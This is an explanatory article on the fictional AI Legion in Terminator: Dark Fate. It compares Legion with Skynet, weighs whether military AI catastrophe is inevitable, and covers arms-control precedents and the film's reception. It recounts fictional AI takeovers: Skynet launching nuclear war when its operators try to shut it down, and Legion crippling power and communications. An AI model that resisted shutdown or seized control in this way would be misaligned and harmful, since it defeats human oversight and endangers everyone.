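# Terminator: Dark Fate (2019) and Legion, the military AI that replaces Skynet

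## What is Legion, and how does it differ from Skynet?

*Terminator: Dark Fate* is a 2019 science fiction action film, the sixth in the series that James Cameron began with *The Terminator* in 1984. Tim Miller directed it, and Cameron returned as a producer and one of five story writers. The enemy in the film is Legion, an AI for cyberwarfare that never appears on screen. Some time after 2020, it brings down civilisation and then sends robots after the survivors. Legion takes the role that Skynet, a fictional US military AI, had in the earlier films.

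In those films a company called Cyberdyne Systems builds Skynet for the American nuclear and air-defence commands. In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997 and takes human decisions out of strategic defence. On 29 August it becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it fires nuclear missiles at Russia, expecting Russia to fire back at the United States. The characters call that day Judgment Day. Survivors led by John Connor eventually win, and as a last resort Skynet sends Terminators, robots that usually look human, back in time to kill John or his mother Sarah. Skynet's origin is circular, because Cyberdyne's engineers developed it from the chip and arm of the first Terminator it sent. At the end of the second film, Sarah, John and a reprogrammed Terminator destroy those parts and most of the research based on them.

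Three later films, released in 2003, 2009 and 2015, brought Skynet back. *Dark Fate* ignores them and continues the story from the 1991 film. Its premise is that Sarah prevented Skynet from ever existing.

Dark Fate opens in 1998. Skynet had sent several Terminators to various dates before it was erased, and one of them finds Sarah and John Connor in Guatemala and shoots John dead. Miller described these Terminators to Gizmodo as "slow bullets". Twenty-two years later, two travellers from 2042 arrive in Mexico City, both looking for Dani Ramos, a young car worker who will one day lead the human Resistance. One is Legion's Terminator, the Rev-9, which can split into a metal skeleton and a liquid-metal body that fight separately. The other is Grace, a human soldier with mechanical implants. Sarah helps Grace protect Dani, and the Terminator that killed John, which now calls itself Carl and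 has developed a conscience, eventually joins them. They destroy the Rev-9 at a hydroelectric dam, where Grace and Carl also die. They cannot reach Legion itself, because in 2020 it has not yet attacked anyone.

### How the takeover happens

Nearly everything the audience learns about Legion comes from Grace, in two conversations and some flashbacks. In the first conversation, in a motel room, Sarah introduces herself as the woman who prevented Judgment Day and saved three billion lives, according to dialogue reproduced by Movie Mistakes. Grace is unimpressed. Her world had Legion instead of Skynet, and she describes Legion as "an AI built for cyber-warfare", as quoted by The A.V. Club. In the second conversation, on a night train, Dani asks about Grace's past, and Grace describes living through the collapse as a child.

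Legion begins its attack by shutting down power grids and communications networks, according to CinemaBlend's *Terminator* timeline guide by Mike Reyes. A second CinemaBlend article by Reyes adds life support. A flashback shows a passenger jet crashing. Legion fires no missiles at this stage and doesn't need to, because it is a cyberwarfare system designed to disable an enemy's networks, and it targets every country.

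The film gives no date for Legion's attack. Gizmodo's article is wrong to place Legion's creation "around 2042", because Grace travels back from that year and was a child when the lights went out. The closing scene shows her in a playground in 2020, aged about ten. Reyes points out that she looks not much younger there than in the flashbacks to the collapse, so the attack probably falls within a few years of the film's present day.

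Summaries of the film differ on who launches the nuclear weapons. In some, Legion sets off a nuclear apocalypse, as Skynet did. In both of Reyes's articles, humans launch the weapons to destroy Legion, but the attempt fails and kills a large part of humanity. In the user-written synopsis on IMDb, humans also turn to nuclear weapons, in desperation after Legion takes control of servers around the world. A scene-by-scene summary on The Movie Spoiler does not mention nuclear weapons at this point, but in it Grace says that a plan to contain Legion failed and that the whole world was at war within three days.

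The version in which humans fire is better supported, because it appears in the more detailed accounts of Grace's story and fits the failed containment plan. The other version may be a loose description of the same events, since Legion's blackout did lead to the launch, or it may confuse Legion with Skynet. None of these accounts specifies which governments fired, what they aimed at, or whether they also fired on one another. If Legion really was running on servers all over the world, according to the IMDb synopsis, a strike against it would have had to hit populated areas, which would explain how an attack on a computer program could kill so many people. This explanation is an inference that Grace does not spell out.

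Survivors go hungry after the bombs fall, and some of them kill Grace's father over a can of peaches, according to the Terminator Wiki's *Grace Harper* page. Grace hides from Legion's drones and from human gangs. Some years later one of these gangs attacks her, and an older Dani steps in. Dani tells the attackers that survivors who prey on each other are doing what Legion wants, and they join her. The fan site TV Tropes describes this as a strategy in which Legion cut the power, waited for people to turn on each other, and then sent in the machines to kill those who were left. Reyes reads the story similarly. This reading is sensible, but the film never shows Legion planning the famine. The evidence on screen is Dani's speech, and she is a resistance leader trying to talk armed men out of a murder.

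By 2042 the Resistance is fighting Legion's robots. The faceless machines Grace fights in the flashbacks are Rev-7s, according to Gizmodo, and serve as infantry, while the Rev-9 is an infiltrator that can copy whatever it touches. CinemaBlend reported before the film's release that the Resistance has learned to use stolen Legion technology on its own soldiers. Grace volunteers for the surgery after a Rev-7 wounds her badly. The finished film does not show how she came to travel in time, but in a deleted scene described by the Terminator Wiki, her unit captures Legion's time machine and finds that a Rev-9 has already gone through it to kill the young Dani.

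The film comes closest to showing what Legion can do through the Rev-9's methods in 2020. Sarah warns that anyone with a phone is now "a walking sensor platform" and guesses that the Rev-9 can access all of that data at any time. She is more or less right. According to Clayton Barr's scene-by-scene notes on the film, the Rev-9 raids a data centre, where it learns which train Dani is taking, and sends a false broadcast telling the US Border Patrol that her party belongs to a drug cartel. It also takes over a surveillance drone and crashes it on the group at the border. The Terminators of the first two films had to look people up in a telephone directory or question them at the door. The Rev-9's methods fit Legion's original job well, though no dialogue connects the two.

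### Who built it

The film does not identify who made Legion. Barr's cast list marks Legion as "mentioned only", and his notes, like the lines quoted above, give its purpose but not its maker. When Sarah hears about it, she says "those assholes never learn"; she assumes the same sort of people are to blame but does not name them. Reyes says outright that its creator is unknown.

Other writers have given conflicting accounts of Legion's origin. The most specific, the IMDb synopsis, says that SAC-NORAD developed Legion and that the loss of Cyberdyne had only set back the US military's plans for autonomous weapons. SAC is the Strategic Air Command, which controlled American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, and NORAD is the joint US and Canadian air-defence command. The SAC-NORAD origin is best treated as unconfirmed. No dialogue on record supports it, and a fan could easily have carried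 the name over from the 1984 film, in which Skynet was built for SAC-NORAD. The real Strategic Air Command also closed in 1992, about three decades before Legion's attack.

In Grace's account, Legion is the AI itself, but Eric Barba, the film's visual effects supervisor, told VFX Voice that the AI "came out of a different company called Legion". The Movie Spoiler also calls Legion a corporation. Barba's word should count for more than a fan's, though he was explaining in passing how the new timeline differs from the Cyberdyne one. A company and its product could share a name, but nobody in the film mentions such a company.

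The reviewer Outlaw Vern (2019) wrote that Legion "was made by the military". That is the natural conclusion to draw from the word "cyberwarfare", but Legion counts as a military AI only in the sense that it had a military purpose. It is unclear whether an army, an intelligence agency or a contractor built it, in which country, and whether it was meant for attack or defence. A review in Lightspeed, a science fiction magazine, calls it "an anti-cyberwarfare measure that took control", which would make it a defensive system that went wrong. Grace's phrase covers both attack and defence. The defensive version has a precedent in *Terminator 3*, one of the films that *Dark Fate* discards, where the military's Skynet software is meant to protect computer systems from cyberattack.

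### The two AIs compared

| | Skynet (first two films) | Legion (*Dark Fate*) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Running US strategic defence | Cyberwarfare |
| Builder | Cyberdyne Systems, for the US military | Not stated |
| First attack | Nuclear missiles fired at Russia | Shutdown of power and communications |
| Who uses nuclear weapons | Skynet, then Russia in reply | Humans, against Legion (the best-supported account) |
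| What humans did to provoke it | Tried to switch it off when it became self-aware | Unknown; the reported attempts to stop it come after the blackout |

Legion and Skynet both had military jobs, but they go to war in different ways. Skynet's makers gave it control of nuclear missiles, so a viewer can identify that single decision as the mistake. Nobody in *Dark Fate* is said to have given Legion a weapon of that kind. Legion does its damage through the ordinary systems that keep people warm and fed, and people cause the rest with bombs they still control. One contributor to TV Tropes is therefore wrong to claim that the two differ only in name and that people built both for the good of mankind.

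The two AIs also differ in motive, as the last row of the table shows. Skynet attacks to defend itself after its operators frighten it, though "self-defense" is a questionable term for killing three billion people. Legion has no stated motive. Gizmodo's writer says that it became self-aware, which may be true but sounds like Skynet's backstory. In some summaries, humans judge Legion a threat, but none of these explains what it had done by then to alarm them.

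From that point on, the two stories closely resemble each other. Legion has Terminators and a time machine, and it tries to kill the Resistance leader in the past. Dani calls its aircraft HKs, short for Hunter-Killers, the old name for Skynet's. Barr notices one small technical difference, a patch of frost that forms where Legion's travellers are about to appear, and suggests that its time machine may work on another principle. Fans on TV Tropes find the likeness hard to accept because the film doesn't explain why an unrelated computer would design a metal skeleton so close to Skynet's.

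### Why the origin is missing

Legion resembles Skynet, but Miller told Gizmodo after the film opened that it did not grow out of salvaged Terminator parts as Skynet did. The ending seems to invite that idea, since the remains of two machines lie at the dam. Miller pointed out that Cyberdyne could keep its find secret in the 1980s and 1990s, whereas in 2020 there would be video of the fights everywhere and some people would know that something strange was going on. Some viewers also thought they saw the Rev-9 absorb a piece of Carl during a fight. Miller said that it absorbs nothing and hesitates because it has run into something that isn't human.

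Miller said that Legion had an origin story, that it was not the same as in the other films, and that a second film would reveal it. His one hint came when Gizmodo asked whether Legion caused its own defeat by sending the Rev-9, since the attack sets Dani on the way to becoming a leader. Miller wondered aloud whether Legion might be winning in 2042 and might know that its earlier losses, and the way it was created, had led it there. If he meant that seriously, Legion's origin could involve a time loop after all, though a different one from Skynet's. But he put it as a "what if", and nothing in the film confirms it.

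Miller told Eric Eisenberg of CinemaBlend that he left all this out because he thought it belonged to later films, which someone else might direct, and he "didn't want to back some other filmmaker into a corner". The writers had outlined three films before production began and then concentrated on the first, but the studios never made the sequels. Miller said he needs to know everything about a story's world, even when only a moment of dialogue reaches the screen. For Grace, he had an eleven-page document, prepared with a science fiction writer, on how her body was rebuilt. He said he had done the same for Legion, and that the dialogue only "brushed the tip of it".

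## Does the film say that a military AI catastrophe is inevitable?

On balance, *Dark Fate* suggests that people will keep trying to build machines like Skynet and leaves open how the attempts turn out. Legion appears decades after Sarah got rid of Skynet, and the film doesn't explain how it came to exist. Some of the dialogue and parts of what Cameron said in interviews support the reading that an AI catastrophe is inevitable. Miller rejected that reading, and the last scene makes little sense if nothing can change.

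### What the characters and the makers say

Grace has the bleakest line. After Sarah lists her achievements in the motel room, Grace replies, as quoted on Movie Mistakes, "You may have changed the future, but you didn't change our fate." Grace lived through the collapse, so she may mean only that it happened. Sarah's reaction, "those assholes never learn", blames people for repeating a mistake, which they could in principle stop doing. Some reviewers took a darker view. Carrie Vaughn wrote in Lightspeed that humanity's path "seems inevitable" and that Sarah looks exhausted by the news, not surprised. The reviewer at the film site Caution Spoilers joked that AI, like nature, abhors a vacuum, but still called the film hopeful.

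Cameron went further than his characters in a 2019 interview with Nerdist. He said Sarah has had to accept that there is probably "a kind of inevitability" in the rise of superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every intellectual task. He then added, apparently as his own view, that the universe is heading that way. He said Sarah had only "kicked the can down the road" and would have the same fight again and again. But he also said that "there has to be a resolution", and that the writers had worked one out for the sequels. So Cameron thought that superintelligence and a conflict over it were bound to come, but he did not say that people would lose or that the AI would have to be military.

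"Personally, I believe that there's no such thing as destiny," Miller told the Georgia Straight just before the film opened. He reasoned that the future can be changed because Sarah had done it once, and that the characters now see the cycle they are in and can choose to leave it. But in Francisco's *Tim Miller avoided a dark fate for Terminator by making it "messier"*, an interview for Inverse, Miller recalled that Cameron had started by asking what happens when Sarah succeeds, and that the answer they chose was "most decidedly bad".

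The ending fits Miller's view better than Grace's. Dani and Sarah watch the young Grace in a playground and drive off to change the future again, though summaries differ on whether they mean to prevent the war or prepare for it. Miller told Gizmodo that this scene came late, after versions in which the two women buried the adult Grace or sent her body down a river in a kind of Viking funeral. He chose a playground, the setting of Sarah's vision of nuclear war in the 1991 film, to suggest that "There's still a chance to fix this".

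The earlier films differ on whether the catastrophe is inevitable. In *Terminator 2*, whose slogan is "no fate but what we make", the heroes seem to have prevented Judgment Day. In *Terminator 3*, John learns that they only delayed it and accepts that nobody could have stopped it. The critic James O'Connor, in Insights' *Unwriting the past and rewriting the future*, saw a further shift in *Dark Fate*, where the danger is no longer specific to Skynet and is a problem humanity will one day create for itself.

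### Whether fate controls events

"Inevitable" can mean that fate fixes events whatever people do, that someone will always build a powerful military AI, or that such an AI will always turn on people. One of these claims can be true without the others. For instance, governments might go on building military AIs for centuries and never lose control of one.

The plot contradicts the idea that events are fated. Sarah prevented Skynet's creation, so it did not kill three billion people in 1997. The new war has a different AI, a later date and a different leader. John's death also counts against fate, because the first two films presented him as humanity's future saviour.

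One detail suggests that the catastrophe may be inevitable. Vaughn notes that Grace learned the "no fate" slogan from the older Dani, who learned it from Sarah. Miller also confirmed to Gizmodo that Dani is the commander who gave Grace a tattoo of Carl's location. The obvious explanation is that this older Dani lived through the events of the film in 2020, drove off with Sarah in its hopeful ending, and still failed to stop Legion. That would also explain why Miller told the Georgia Straight that the cycle was an ouroboros, a snake that eats its own tail. But he thought the characters could break it, and the series has a precedent, since Skynet's origin was also a loop until Sarah destroyed the parts it depended on.

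Miller and Cameron also argued over whether humans should be winning or losing the war in 2042. Miller described the dispute on the KCRW podcast The Business, as Complex (2019) reported that November. He wanted Legion to be so powerful that the only way to beat it was to go back in time and "strangle it in the crib". Cameron asked what was dramatic about humans losing, and Miller asked what was dramatic about humans who are winning and just need to keep winning. Adam Holmes of CinemaBlend judged that Miller got his way, because Grace's side is struggling when she leaves.

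They were arguing about drama, but the choice affects how bleak the story is. If humans can win the war, civilisation can recover from the catastrophe, and it matters less that Sarah could not prevent it for good. If they can't, everything depends on prevention, which Cameron expected to fail repeatedly. The finished film has some of both. The Resistance is losing, yet when Dani asks how they win, Grace answers "by keeping you alive", so she is counting on Dani to lead the war, not on preventing it.

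### The arms-race argument

The film gives Legion a purpose, cyberwarfare, but does not explain why its makers built so powerful a system. Cameron had suggested a motive for such projects in September 2017, when he and Miller spoke to The Hollywood Reporter. The production company republished the interview as Skydance's *James Cameron Sounds the Alarm on Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Cameron made an arms-race argument, citing a recent remark by Vladimir Putin that the nation that perfects AI will dominate the world. After that, he said, every country can tell itself that it would never have built such a weapon, but that its rivals are now doing so and it has to "beat them to the punch".

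Cameron also thought that only large companies and defence departments could afford to build a machine smarter than people, so its makers would be teaching it either greed or killing. The AI scientists he met reminded him of the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, who hoped to power the world but whose discovery was first used to destroy two cities. Even so, he stopped short of calling an AI disaster inevitable, saying only that it "can happen, and it may even happen".

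His argument works if coming second is worse than a world in which both sides have the weapon. That condition fails with Legion, which attacks every country, so whoever built it first gained nothing. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to superintelligence, makes a similar objection. It argues that those who want the United States to race assume superintelligence would bring a sudden leap in military power and a decisive advantage, and that these same assumptions make the race extremely dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing states could automate nuclear decisions, and that humanity could lose control of AI altogether.

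A government that believed this would have a selfish reason to hold back, but it might still race if it thought its rival did not believe it. Paul Scharre, a specialist in military AI, doubts that the current rivalry is an arms race. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he noted that AI takes up roughly 1% of the US defence budget and described an "adoption competition", in which the military that best learns to use the technology wins. This makes Cameron's picture look exaggerated, but it offers little reassurance about Legion, because Scharre expects the fastest and most dangerous adoption to come in cyberwarfare, where the environment is digital and logistics don't slow AI down.

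### A weapon that states gave up in advance

Rivalry does not always prevail, because states have renounced a weapon before trying it in battle. In October 1995, a conference in Vienna adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), an account by a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes this as the first time since 1868 that states had banned a weapon before its use in battle.

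The ban on blinding laser weapons almost failed. Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue in 1986, when most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. In January 1995, the United States was the only country to oppose a protocol outright. By that spring, the Chinese company Norinco was advertising a portable laser that could injure an enemy's eyes, and the US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted system that could blind people a kilometre away. Human Rights Watch then published its research on American laser weapons, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary. The Pentagon changed its position on 1 September, which *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) called a "stunning reversal" of a 22-year-old policy. The Army dropped its rifle-mounted laser the following month.

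Experts at Red Cross meetings in 1990 and 1991 also thought the spread of these lasers was inevitable if development continued, according to Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, which proposes the ban as a model for autonomous weapons. Twenty years after the ban, no state had used one in armed conflict. So states do not always use the weapons they can build.

The ban on blinding lasers may not be a good precedent for AI. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, Crootof (2015) replied to Human Rights Watch by listing twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. Only one, the engagement of campaigners, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. States knew exactly what they were giving up with blinding lasers, and they lost little because they could still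 dazzle an enemy temporarily. Autonomy is far more useful, governments disagree about where it begins, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a weapon is choosing its own targets. Crootof thought autonomous weapons had more in common with crossbows and submarines, which states had failed to ban, but she still wanted a treaty to regulate autonomous weapons.

Verification was a weak point even for lasers. Ten states also wanted to prohibit production, but four objected that this would require verification measures, and the final text left production out. The protocol has no inspections and does not prevent development or stockpiling, as the Federation of American Scientists points out. The ban has probably held because the weapon was worth so little. A cyberwarfare AI would be worth much more to its owner, and software is easier to hide than a laser on a rifle. Governments also have not settled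 on definitions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2024 position paper by Simmons-Edler and colleagues in which a consensus on levels of autonomy is still a recommendation. The laser ban shows that states can exercise restraint, but it is weak evidence that they would do so with something like Legion.

### When people believe that AI is inevitable

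Some scholars think that talk of inevitability helps bring military AI about. In *Myth, Power, and Agency*, a collection of essays in the journal Minds and Machines, Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues (2025) call it a "self-fulfilling prophecy". They argue that officials, technology companies and investors tell stories about unstoppable progress, the stories crowd out debate, and governments then give the companies money and authority. One contributor, Marijn Hoijtink, describes how armed forces now treat war zones such as Ukraine as laboratories. They regard failure as a necessary step towards success, so failed experiments do not count against the programme.

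*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, in which William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal argued that attempts to pause AI were unfeasible, and the study attributes his position to a belief in technological inevitability. He may instead have judged a pause impractical based on the facts, so the hearings don't prove that the belief caused the policy. The essays in *Myth, Power, and Agency* are also interpretive and do not test whether sceptical governments build fewer weapons. These doubts do not undermine the more modest point that somebody makes a decision at each step. The historian Alex Roland, cited in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), wrote that technology "opens the door" and people decide whether to go through it.

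### Carl and the "soft apocalypse"

Even if someone always builds a powerful military AI, it might not turn on people. Carl, the Skynet Terminator that killed John, is the film's counterexample. Cameron told Nerdist that he imagined a learning computer, designed to blend in, that goes more than twenty years without new orders and becomes as human as it can. Earlier films had one Terminator programmed to kill and another programmed to protect, and in his view neither had free will. Carl discovers morality without anyone directing it. Vaughn notes that Carl comes to understand what it took from Sarah by helping to raise a boy. Miller told Nerdist in a separate interview that the character became more human over time in every draft, and only the degree varied.

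Carl's example shows that machines in this story are not hostile by nature, but it shows less about Legion. Carl developed a conscience only after it had shot a child on orders and nobody was left to command it, while Legion's machines are still at war. No one in the film can tell whether Carl is typical, because Sarah destroys other Terminators as they arrive, before they have time to change. Cameron supports the idea by citing a conversation with unnamed AI scientists, who told him that an AI equal or superior to humans would need emotions, but that claim is disputed.

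Miller did not expect an AI to turn on people the way Legion does. In the 2017 interview he said that killing humans seemed beneath such a being, and that he chose to believe AIs would be "better than us". He worried more about "programs gone wrong", such as one with the goal of destroying cancer that wipes out humanity because humans are a source of cancer. That program would be following its instructions rather than rebelling.

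By 2019 he had a different fear, which he described to the Georgia Straight as a "soft apocalypse". People would find that AI makes better decisions than they do and gradually stop making their own, without any machine attacking them. He thought the result could be worse than nuclear war. This forecast is oddly fatalistic, since he had just denied that destiny exists, but he had already doubted in 2017 that anyone could put obstacles in AI's way.

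Researchers have done little work on the kind of disaster in the film, according to *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025). Ethicists who study military AI have concentrated on physical weapons and on who is responsible when one kills, and much less on loss of control. The main exception is work on AI connected to nuclear or biological weapons, a scenario closer to Skynet than to Legion.

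### Why stopping one project is not enough

A calculation with invented numbers helps show what Sarah achieved. If ten independent projects each carry a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance that all ten avoid one is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 65%.

| What people do | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 65% |
| Stop one project | About 61% |
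| Stop nine projects | 10% |
| Cut the risk of all ten to 1% each | About 10% |

Sarah's strategy of stopping one project lowers the total risk by only about four percentage points. Making all ten projects safer does as much good as stopping nine of them. The example is a little unfair to her, because she had learned from time travelers that Skynet would attack, and destroying it gave the world more than twenty extra years. But she had no such warning about anyone else's project.

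The same arithmetic applies to Cameron's idea that the fight keeps coming back. Repetition makes a catastrophe inevitable only if the risk from each new project doesn't fall fast enough. With twenty projects at 10% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 88%, and it approaches certainty as more follow. But if the first project has a 10% risk and each later one is half as risky as the one before, the chance never rises above about 19%.

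Real projects would not be independent. They might all copy the same design, and in the extreme case either all of them fail or none do, so the total is just 10% and stopping one project changes nothing. Rivals also react to each other. If one project closes, the others may feel less rushed and take more care, which would make Sarah's strategy better than it looks in the table. Or a new project may replace the one that closed, which brings the total back to 65%. The film is closest to this case, although nothing in it suggests that Legion's builders had heard of Skynet.

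## How was the film received, and what did critics make of Legion?

*Dark Fate* lost its studios more than $100 million, although most critics gave it mildly favourable reviews. Critics who discussed Legion usually treated it as Skynet under another name, and only a few thought the repetition served a purpose.

### The box office

The film cost $185–196 million to make. It opened in the United States and Canada on 1 November 2019 and took $29.0 million there in its first weekend, below forecasts of $40–47 million. It grossed $261.1 million worldwide. The Numbers, a box-office database, lists a lower total of $250.4 million, and the difference is entirely in earnings outside North America.

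Cinemas keep roughly half of ticket revenue, which left the studios with about $130 million. Marketing and distribution cost $80–100 million on top of the budget, according to Newshub (2019), so the studios spent at least $265 million.

People at rival studios first guessed the film could lose $100 million. Three days after the American release, The Playlist (2019) repeated The Hollywood Reporter's estimate of about $120 million. Deadline later put the loss at $122.6 million, a figure also given in GameSpot's *Here Are The Top 5 Biggest Box Office Flops Of 2019*. Only the X-Men film *Dark Phoenix* lost more that year. Paramount, Skydance and Disney had each put up 30% of the budget, and the Chinese company Tencent paid the rest. They had high hopes for China, but the film opened there to about $28 million, below forecasts of at least $40 million.

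*Dark Fate* had a small opening despite playing in 4,086 North American cinemas, which Boxoffice Pro noted was the widest release in the series. *Terminator 2* had opened in 1991 with $31.7 million, or nearly $60 million in 2019 money, from 2,274 screens. In its second weekend, *Dark Fate* fell by 63% and dropped to fifth place.

Most people who saw the film liked it. Its audience score on the review site Rotten Tomatoes is 82%, and cinemagoers polled by CinemaScore gave it a B+, the same grade as the three sequels whose events it ignores. Rotten Tomatoes also counts 70% of 350 critics' reviews as positive, but mild approval counts the same as strong praise in that percentage, so it makes the reviews look more favourable than they were. The critics' average rating was 6.2 out of 10, and Metacritic's weighted average was 54 out of 100.

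### Skynet under another name

The A.V. Club called the film's science fiction "a listless skimming of hot-button issues", citing migrant detention at the US-Mexico border, smartphone tracking, and the AI built for cyberwarfare. The reviewer complained that the film raises these issues but doesn't use them to make the old war between humans and machines frightening in a new way. That is a little harsh, since the Rev-9's tracking and hacking do matter to the plot, but a viewer could easily take them for ordinary Terminator abilities.

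The most direct criticism of Legion comes from a review of 1 November 2019, almost certainly written by Tasha Robinson for The Verge and copied by the site techyes (2019). Robinson objected that the film's writers establish that Legion isn't Skynet but "don't bother to make one distant human-hating AI distinctive from the other". She complained that Legion has no motive and that the audience gets no hint of who created it beyond "the military". Grace says even less about its creator in her quoted lines. Robinson called Legion and the Rev-9 "entirely generic enemies", there to set off car chases and gunfights.

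Robinson was right that the film doesn't explain Legion's motive or who made it. Miller planned to explain both in later films, but that didn't help viewers of this one. The criticism that Legion and Skynet are indistinguishable is weaker, because they attack in different ways. Still, the film spends so little time on the difference that reviewers can hardly be blamed for missing it.

Several other critics made the same point more lightly. The Austin Chronicle called the switch from Skynet to Legion a remix. In Review Online (2019) referred wearily to "a whole other malevolent AI called Legion" and found the sequels "the same but different". Flick Filosopher argued that the future keeps resetting to much the same end and that the series, despite being about time travel, is stuck in the past.

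Deep Focus Review made the more specific objection that it is odd for an entirely different AI to also invent killer robots, and for these to also be called Terminators. This is the hardest criticism to answer from inside the story, since Miller ruled out the easy explanation of salvaged parts.

The reviewer at Cheat Sheet accepted the premise that if Skynet is stopped, "some fool is going to create Legion", but objected to the machines' strategy. The reviewer argued that by now they should have enough data to see that somebody will always replace the leader they kill, and should stop sending robots back. That is a fair criticism of Skynet, but Legion has no such data because Skynet never existed in its timeline, and the film shows it sending only one Terminator.

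### Critics who liked the repetition

A minority of critics thought retelling the story was a good idea. The m0vie blog (2019) regarded *Dark Fate* as a sensible remake, after *Terminator 3* and *Terminator Salvation* had made continuing the story look pointless. Its critic agreed that replacing Skynet with Legion was as superficial as giving the Terminator a new model number, but thought the repetition helped Sarah's story. When someone asks why she is risking everything for Dani, she answers "Because I was her", a line that depends on the plot closely following the 1984 film.

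In *The Best Terminator Movie Since T2*, a retrospective for Inverse five years after the release, Rory Doherty asked whether Skynet had ever been the only enemy, or whether people were complicit in their own extinction, and whether it mattered which AI tried to destroy the world. Doherty attributed Skynet to militarism, overreaching technology companies and a weaker sense of common purpose, and said nobody had solved any of these problems since 1991. Grace has never heard of Skynet or of what Sarah gave up to stop it, which Doherty thought made audiences question what they take for granted in the series.

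If Doherty is right, Legion's lack of a history is an advantage, because a detailed origin would again let viewers blame one company or one engineer. This generous reading gives a good reason for a second AI to exist, but not for it to have Skynet's skeletons and time machine. Doherty also had to supply the causes, since the film shows nothing of the society that built Legion except Sarah's remark about people who never learn.

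Carrie Vaughn's review in Lightspeed praised the film's move from John Connor to Sarah and Dani. Vaughn called John a "McGuffin", an object that exists to set a plot going, and argued that the story had always been Sarah's because she decided to try to stop Judgment Day. In the film, Sarah assumes that Dani matters as the future mother of a leader, which is how the machines once saw Sarah, but Grace tells her that Dani is the leader. Vaughn also liked meeting Dani as an ordinary worker, because the audience can then see how much she changes. The review focuses on the heroes and gives Legion only a few sentences, and Vaughn does not seem to want more about it.

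Vaughn and The A.V. Club disagreed about the border scenes. The A.V. Club thought the film only touched on the subject, while Vaughn saw "really pointed commentary" in a film whose saviour of humanity is Mexican and whose heroes end up in a detention centre. Miller said he had not meant the scene as a political statement, and that it followed from starting the story in Mexico and travelling north. His account is closer to The A.V. Club's view, though viewers may reasonably find more in a scene than its director intended.

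### John Connor's death

The opening scene, in which a Terminator shoots the teenage John, angered more people than anything about Legion. Matt Goldberg of Collider thought it went for shock value and made *Terminator 2* pointless. Richard Roeper of the Chicago Sun-Times complained that the film disposes of John "in almost casual fashion". Edward Furlong, who played John in 1991 and whose face the effects team recreated for the scene, was unhappy too. He worked on the film for one day. Linda Hamilton, who plays Sarah, expected the scene to upset fans because she considered John the real protagonist of the series.

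Commenters under The A.V. Club's review worked out the twist from the review's hints and compared it with *Alien 3*, which kills two survivors of *Aliens* at the start. Cameron, who directed *Aliens*, had criticised that decision, so some commenters could not understand why he would do the same to his own characters.

Ian Sandwell of Digital Spy defended John's death, arguing that John mainly existed to motivate other characters and had no war to lead once Sarah had eliminated Skynet. This is sound as far as the plot goes, and it explains why the writers could give Legion a different opponent. But it doesn't answer the objection. Fans cared about John because he and Sarah had earned a happy ending, and his usefulness in a war had little to do with it. Separately, Corey Plante of Inverse worried that each AI and hero matters less when the series can always produce another.

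### What the makers blamed

Miller first suggested that some people were ready to dislike the film after three disappointing sequels, and that others resented a sixth instalment of anything. By 2022 he was blunter, saying he had believed that if he made a good movie he wanted to see, it would do well, but "I was wrong". He wondered whether film-makers had already explored *Terminator* enough.

Cameron blamed the casting. He had refused to make the film without Arnold Schwarzenegger, and Miller had wanted Hamilton. Cameron said in 2022 that the film might have survived having either of them but not both, because two leads in their sixties and seventies made it "your granddad's Terminator movie". He remained fairly happy with the result, and in 2024 he ranked it third in the series, behind the two he directed. Hamilton said that year that she was proud of the work but couldn't say she loved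 the film, which she had watched once and found too fast. Schwarzenegger said in 2023 that the fifth and sixth films were "just not well written".

The figures fit Miller's explanation better than Schwarzenegger's. A weak script can hurt ticket sales once people have seen a film, but *Dark Fate* was in trouble on its first day, when few people had. The audience scores also suggest that those who bought tickets were reasonably satisfied. Mackenzie Davis, who played Grace, said in 2020 that she loved the film but there was no demand for it. Cameron's explanation may also be right, since younger people would have seen from the trailers and posters who the film was for. None of these explanations involves Legion. A better villain might have improved the reviews, but it probably would not have filled cinemas on the opening weekend.

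### What happened to Legion afterwards

The film's failure ended the plan to explain Legion. In October 2019, Schwarzenegger was still saying Cameron would start writing the next film early in 2020, for release in 2022. Within days of the American opening, people close to Skydance told The Hollywood Reporter that the company had no plans for another. Davis later described an idea for a seventh film, set during the future war, about a different version of Grace and without Schwarzenegger. This film might have shown much more of Legion, but the studios never made it.

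The main addition since then is a computer game, *Terminator: Dark Fate – Defiance*, which Slitherine published in February 2024. It is a real-time tactics game set about ten years after Legion's Judgment Day. The player directs squads and vehicles of the Founders, a group of former US military personnel, in battle. In multiplayer, players can also fight as Legion.

*Defiance* gives Legion a larger army. Slitherine's preview of the faction introduced the Rev-6, a fast humanoid machine that fights in squads of three and can carry any infantry weapon. It is an earlier version of the skeleton inside the Rev-9, so Legion apparently developed its Terminators in stages. The preview also described Spiderbots, light walking platforms that support the infantry with cannons and guided missiles. These details fill in some of the military history between the blackout and 2042, but the preview doesn't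 explain who built Legion or why it attacked, and only calls its plans "sinister".

Cameron has since returned to *Terminator*, but the new film is still at an early stage. Reports that he was developing a script for a reboot appeared in May 2023. The German newspaper Express reported in *Krieg der Zeiten* (2026) that another film was in the works. According to *"Скайнет" обогнал кино* ("Skynet has overtaken cinema"), an article on the Russian games site PlayGround.ru, he is stuck on the script because real AI is developing too quickly for him to settle on a future that would still look new.

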